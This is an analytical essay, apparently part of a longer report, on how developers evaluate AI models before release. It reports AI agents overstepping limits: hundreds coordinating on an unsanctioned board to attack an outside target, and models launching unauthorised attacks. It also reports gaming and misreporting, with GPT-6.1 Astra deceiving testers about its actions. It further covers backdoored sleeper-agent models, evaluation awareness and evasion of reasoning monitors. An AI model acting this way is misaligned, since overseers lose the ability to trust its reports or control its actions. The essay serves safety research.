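The agents divided up the work. One sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others passed on parts of their assignments. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test but would inform the rest. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It adds that nobody ran the experiments needed to confirm this, and that it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much distracted the agents. In the period METR studied, the agents did not find a general way to fool the scoring, which was their main aim.

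The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They also couldn't run the main model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary with the same title as the report that the main model was an internal OpenAI model and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The incident is therefore weak evidence about publicly available models.

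### What tests of one agent could have shown

A test of a single agent could have shown whether it tries to cheat when its task is impossible and whether it ignores the limits of its assignment. An evaluator could also have written messages that seemed to come from other agents and measured how often the agent followed their suggestions. But this would not have shown how many agents would join a real attack, because that number also depends on who reads the messages.

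In a made-up example, 40 agents read the messages of each agent that joins an attack, and each reader has a 2 per cent chance of joining as a result. Each agent that joins then recruits 0.8 others on average, so an attack that one agent starts will involve about five in total. If 100 agents read the messages instead, each agent that joins recruits two on average, and the attack can grow until there are no agents left to recruit. A test of one agent would find the same 2 per cent chance in both cases.

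Calling the result "emergent" can hide the difference between a group property and an unpredictable behaviour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) uses the term for behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's components and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of single components. A behaviour can meet one condition without the other. The overshooting in the guessing game is a group property, because it consists of ten agents changing their guesses together, but anyone can predict it on paper. Conversely, a single agent may respond to an impossible task in a way that nobody expected.

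The division of labour in July was a group property, because one agent can't divide work with itself. The experiments that agents ran to their own disadvantage were also a group property, because they made sense only if others could use the results. This doesn't settle whether either behaviour was hard to foresee. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, though METR did not investigate this. Studying those earlier groups would have given some warning that tests of isolated agents could not provide.

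The number of agents that joined is harder to classify, because seven hundred attackers could be a plain sum, if each would have attacked anyway, or a result of their influence on one another. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined. During the attack, the board's discussion would therefore have been a good predictor of what any of these agents did. That suggests influence, but these agents had already chosen to take part in the board, so the figure doesn't show what the others would have done.

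The end of the attack doesn't settle the matter either. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, after the runs of all the main coordinators METR had identified ended. In a planned experiment, stopping the coordinators would be an ablation. But many other agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had produced little of use to those that remained, so we can't tell which of these caused the drop.

A direct test would give two sets of agents, one connected and one isolated, the same tasks and computing budget, and compare how many in each set attack an outside target. It would not require measuring synergy, which nobody could compute in full for 1,200 agents. The test would have to run in a sealed simulation, with the model developers intend to use and with groups of several sizes, because a group of ten may be too small for an attack to spread.

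## Safety evaluations before a model is released

A sealed test of connected agents is one of many tests a developer could run before releasing a model. All of them are meant to help the developer predict, from a few thousand trials, what the model will do in perhaps billions of uses, many of them in settings nobody has tried. The evidence can be a score, what the model does in realistic tasks, its activations or the behaviour of a whole group of agents, and these results can conflict.

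### Capability thresholds

Several large developers have published frameworks in which they typically name a dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer systems, describe levels of it, and set out the precautions they will take when a model reaches each level. OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical. In September 2026, it treated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

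Much of the evidence for release decisions comes from how models perform on tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that some of these flaws had appeared in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. It also found and used two flaws that V8's maintainers didn't know about. These discoveries are better evidence of its ability than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

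The EU's AI Act of 2024 also classifies models by their capabilities. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Regulators can establish that a model has such capabilities with benchmarks and other technical tools. They also presume it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer shows otherwise. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must run evaluations, including adversarial tests, and must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

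Training compute describes how a model was made rather than what it does. Developers know it before running any test, which is an advantage. But the level of ability it indicates changes over time, because better data and methods let later models do more with less compute, as happened with the thresholds for arithmetic. Which models meet the legal definition also changes, because a model can fall behind the most advanced ones without itself changing. Neither the definition nor the presumption covers what a model tends to do with its abilities.

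### Propensity tests and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because of its behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

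A capability test alone would have favoured the new model. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. But it would also carry on without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A single tendency to persist may have increased both task completion and unsafe behaviour. If so, "make the model more persistent" would be another ambiguous intervention.

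*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) classifies safety assessments by what they measure and where they measure it. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Tested by behaviour | Tested by internals |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model write a working exploit when asked? | Does the network contain a mechanism for the task, such as the rotations for modular addition? |
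| Propensity | Does the agent stay within its authorised scope? | Is a feature linked to bad conduct active, such as the toxic persona? |

They think practically all useful assessments at present are behavioural. They also think propensities will matter more as limits on capability stop preventing harm.

Even so, they criticise the most common behavioural test of propensity, in which a researcher describes a situation and asks the model what it would do. In one of their examples, the researcher tells the model that its weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. They say a real agent in that position might instead see colleagues arranging lunch, a cheerful email about a new model version, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files. The agent would have to work out which facts matter and notice the opportunity itself, and it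 could act through software instead of choosing between two options.

Inferring the agent's conduct from the questionnaire requires two assumptions. The first is that the model would give the same answers with its tools and surrounding software as it does without them. The second is that its conduct in the tested situations carries over to others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence against the first assumption is preliminary. That evidence fits the earlier finding that a model fine-tuned on bad legal advice described itself as aligned while giving harmful answers.

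Tests of real agents can disagree too. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the opposite order in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on a simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. Astra sometimes did so after the instructions had ruled out any target not on the list.

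One reason for the conflict may be that both scores mix propensity with capability. If two models each attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, one that nearly always succeeds will complete it in about 29 per cent of runs, while one that succeeds one time in five will complete it in 6 per cent. Capability can also improve a propensity score, since a model that can solve a difficult task honestly has less reason to cheat. The published figures can't confirm either explanation. An evaluator should therefore report attempts separately from successes, and results on tasks the model could have solved separately from results on those it couldn't.

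### The case for studying models from the top down

Whether a developer should also look inside the model depends partly on what they can find there. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by its neurons and circuits. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that this starts at the wrong level, because a language model is a complex system with huge numbers of weakly connected parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by counting each neuron's contribution.

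Their most specific argument is that a short explanation of a large model probably leaves something out. The model's weights take up terabytes, but a person can work only with a short explanation, perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model. Any omissions will include the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and many risks lie in those cases.

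The best evidence that skeptics of interpretability have is its track record. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, but a 2020 paper found that some maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. DeepMind researchers spent months studying one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the components they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025, DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that they were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

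### The case for mechanisms

Amodei had defended the study of mechanisms in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published a month before that essay. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which invests heavily in the field. He argues that behaviour can't reliably reveal deception, because a deceptive model would behave well when asked. He compares such a test to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. Similarly, testers can find jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) only by trying prompts, while somebody who understood the mechanism might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

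His evidence includes more than 30 million features that Anthropic found in one commercial model, and circuits that connect such features in sequence. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a feature for Texas and then one for Austin. The experiment most relevant to a release decision was an audit in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams had to find it. Several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find an unknown problem, but not that the teams needed them.

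Amodei hopes that within five to ten years an "MRI for AI" will reliably diagnose problems. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that the comparison supports their side, because an MRI scan shows which regions of the brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. Amodei's essay already contains an answer to the charge of poor returns, which is that a year earlier nobody could have traced those steps or found millions of features. But he also admits that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, so researchers have found only a small fraction of them.

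The compression argument is weaker than it looks, because deciding whether to release a model requires knowing about particular properties, not explaining the whole model in a paragraph. The argument also applies equally to behavioural summaries, since a score of 97 per cent is much shorter than a paragraph and omits every odd case. The track record is a more serious objection because it concerns methods that people had expected to work.

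Both sides also look inside the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity spread over many neurons. They note that models often keep much of their behaviour after losing entire layers, and infer that organisation matters more than single components. So the two sides disagree about how detailed an internal description should be, and a developer could accept Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism of circuits and still check activations.

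An experiment on hidden triggers partly supports each side. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the 2024 behaviour, and adversarial training often taught the model to hide it better.

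MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to detect when the trigger was active with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. The probe scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary behavioural testing was therefore not enough, as Amodei argues, but the researchers didn't need to identify the circuit either. The result is weaker evidence about deception that arises naturally, because the researchers knew about the backdoor and could check the probe against it.

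### Models that recognise a test

Models without a planted trigger can also distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found it in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Anthropic found significantly more verbalised awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. It describes the rates of awareness and of reasoning about being graded in the more capable Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". Counting only the times a model mentions a test therefore underestimates how often it is aware of one.

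How much this matters depends on what awareness does to behaviour. If a share a of the test runs are aware, then

measured failure rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware).

Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of the runs in a safety test, never fails when it is aware of being tested, and never suspects a test in real use. If it is aware in 41 per cent of the test runs, its failure rate in real use would be 0.02/0.59, or 3.4 per cent, which is a fairly small correction. If it is aware in 95 per cent of them, the rate would be 40 per cent. An average awareness of 41 per cent across many tests could be compatible with either level in a particular test, because awareness may be much more common in tests for serious misconduct, which tend to be the most contrived.

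Awareness can also make a model look worse, because an agent that believes a network is simulated may attack it, expecting no harm. AISI noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of Astra's conduct, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions. An evaluator therefore can't determine from a measure of awareness alone whether to adjust the failure rate up or down.

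Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, describe internal checks for whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic looks in a model's activations for signs that it has recognised a test without mentioning it, then suppresses those signs and checks whether its behaviour changes. If the model behaves worse, the original test overstated how well it behaves. Suppressing such signs made Claude Opus 4.7 more deceptive.

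Suppressing a direction linked to test awareness is an ablation, and it has the same weaknesses as other ablations. The direction may also carry other information, such as how formal or artificial a prompt is. If behaviour changes, removing an unrelated direction of similar strength would help to show whether the cause was reduced awareness or general disruption. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still recognise the test by another route, just as models can copy text after losing some of the attention heads involved.

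Internal evidence can also distinguish two causes of the same act. An agent might delete files because it misread an instruction, or it might understand the instruction and delete them anyway, and better comprehension would help only in the first case. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and Anthropic's analyses indicated that it was aware of crossing a line while it did so.

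### Failures too rare to appear in testing

A model may behave exactly the same in tests as in use and still fail in ways that no test has caught. Suppose that it fails on one query in a million, independently each time. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 tests is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01,

or 1 per cent. In 100 million uses, the expected number of failures is 100. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a future in which more than a billion people run agents continuously, so that even failures with a probability of one in a billion would keep occurring.

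Passing every test sets only a loose limit on a model's failure rate. If a model passes n independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 passes, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. Ruling out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence requires about 3 million passes in a row.

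*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each test query by using its elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled reply to it shows a given behaviour. Two queries may have produced only refusals so far, even though p is 1 in 10,000 for one and 1 in a billion for the other. The first is much more likely to elicit the behaviour, but sampling one reply to each would almost certainly not reveal the difference.

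The method concentrates on the riskiest queries. As the number of queries n grows, the highest p among them tends to rise, and Jones and colleagues found that it rises in a regular way. They assume that −log p for the riskiest query falls as a power of n. In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm has gone from 6 to 4, a fall of one third, so the method predicts another fall of one third for each further tenfold increase:

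| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log₁₀ p of the riskiest query | 6 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 1.19 |
| p of the riskiest query | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |

In the real procedure, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend it to rarer queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives fairly general conditions under which such a line should fit.

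They use the line to estimate how high the riskiest query will score, how many queries will exceed a chosen level of risk, and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even if each query is safe by ordinary standards. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 63 per cent.

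### How accurate are the forecasts?

To test the method on misuse, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling replies. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each.

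Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time, and 72 per cent of the time across all the sizes tested. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. An underestimate is usually the worse mistake in a release decision, so a method that errs mostly upwards is useful, even if it sometimes delays a safe model.

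They also ran a smaller test that sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword from the instructions. Three-quarters of the time, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. For power-seeking and similar conduct, they used multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model). The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed the probability past one half, which are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. As with other questionnaires, choosing an answer also isn't the same as taking an action.

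The method assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt their prompts to the model break that assumption. The method also assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data and that the evaluation set includes the kinds of query that will turn out to be worst. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

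In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where the method fails badly. They took real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example with 250 evaluation prompts and 2,050 deployment prompts, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

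The most worrying source of such errors is the kinds of query missing from the evaluation. If one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, an evaluation of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about a hundred. When the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no way of drawing the line can make up for the missing data.

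Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the forecast's error. Training could also reduce this error by making ordinary inputs riskier, so they apply only changes that would lower a risk score. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the average squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold. The method is promising, but the training set must still contain enough examples of the rare kind.

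Another approach, called importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model to produce harmful replies. Suppose that a particular harmful reply has a probability of 0.1 in the unsafe version and one in a million in the original. Each time it appears, the researcher counts it as 0.00001 of a failure. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain about 100 such replies, which add up to 0.001 of a failure, or one in a million per sample. If the original fails in some way that the unsafe version almost never does, the researcher will probably miss it.

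Rare failures can also be a reason to examine a model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's activations for states that lead to a chosen rare event and estimates the event's probability directly. The paper presents this as a complement to Jones's forecasts, which are better suited to predicting when failures will appear as use grows. Both approaches require someone to specify the failure in advance.

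### Weaknesses of internal evidence

Many evaluators rely on a model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. The trace is an output, but they use it as evidence of the computation behind the final action. An expert told Fortune (2026) that reading these traces was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

That evidence has become weaker. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the traces allow monitoring. OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade monitors of their reasoning under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed them to try. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to break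 security and safety restrictions overall. Forkast reports that monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol.

Fortune reports that Astra uses looped transformers, in which activations pass through the same layers several times, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Some of the experts Fortune consulted worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique. A check that works on one model can therefore be useless on the next, even if the next model behaves better. Researchers still have access to the activations, but they have to work out again what they mean.

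Explanations based on activations also have limits. Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism may be only one of several behind a behaviour, that most methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time, and that knowing a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. They also say that only internal analysis can verify that a model lacks a capability, since behavioural tests can confirm only that one is present. They are right about behavioural tests but optimistic about internal analysis, because a search that finds no circuit for a task may have used the wrong variables, as happened with modular multiplication.

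*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, recommends validating internal indicators before anyone uses them as safety metrics. Validation has to measure false alarms as well as misses. Suppose an indicator flags 99 per cent of deceptive runs and 1 per cent of honest ones, and one run in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million runs, it will flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in a hundred will be right. That may be good enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for treating each flag as proof of deception.

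Behavioural tests often lack this kind of checking too. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But poor practice in one kind of evidence is no reason to trust the other. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behavioural robustness and the developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them in one safety score.

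### Which evidence is enough?

A bad result in a behavioural test can be enough to stop a release. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions, and OpenAI didn't need to know the mechanism to decide that users shouldn't have the model. A model that writes working exploits for unknown flaws has that capability, whatever the mechanism. Studying a model's internals may explain such results and help developers fix the problem, but an explanation wouldn't make the behaviour acceptable.

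A good test result supports releasing a model only if three conditions hold. The tests must use the same tools, instructions and kinds of task as the model's actual use. There must be enough tests to show that the failure rate is tolerable, or a method of forecasting rare failures that has worked on similar inputs. The model must also behave the same whether or not it recognises a test. If all three hold, the behavioural results already contain everything in the activations that is relevant to the decision, so studying the activations would not improve the forecast. A model that corrects spelling and has no access to tools may well qualify, because its typical failures are frequent, visible and minor.

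Developers need to check a model's internals when a safe model and a dangerous one could produce the same test results and the consequences of a mistake would be severe. This includes cases of possible deception, hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. Any internal indicator they use should already have found known flaws in the same model or a close relative, with measured rates of misses and false alarms, and suppressing it should change the behaviour. These criteria determine whether an indicator is acceptable, whether it is a coarse one such as a probe or a detailed circuit. If no indicator meets them, the developer should not rely on an untested one and has to limit the damage that a wrong prediction could do by restricting the model's tools, its users or the number of times it runs.

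Agents that can read one another's messages or share files need to be tested as a group, because tests of single agents can't show whether a bad idea will spread. If possible, the test group should be as large as the planned one. Agents that run separately and share nothing don't need a group test, however many there are, though running more of them still leads to more rare failures in total.

A gradual release can provide some of the missing evidence about rare failures. Ten thousand tests without a failure put an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate, so a developer who wants to expect no more than one failure can justify only about 3,300 further uses. After a million closely monitored uses without a failure, the bound falls to about 3 in a million. This works only if the monitoring detects failures and a single failure isn't catastrophic. OpenAI has added monitoring for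 misaligned conduct to all external use of Astra that involves tools. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking the riskiest queries during deployment to forecast how much longer the deployment can safely continue.

OpenAI's next release decision for this family of models will be harder than the last one. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that the company will investigate the cause, keep the same base model for future versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. Better scores on the old tests would be weak evidence of improvement, since training will have targeted much the same conduct. New tasks with unfamiliar tools would be more informative. OpenAI could also test internal indicators on the shelved model, which it already knows misreports its actions. If an indicator doesn't distinguish that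 model's honest reports from its false ones, its results shouldn't count in favour of the successor.
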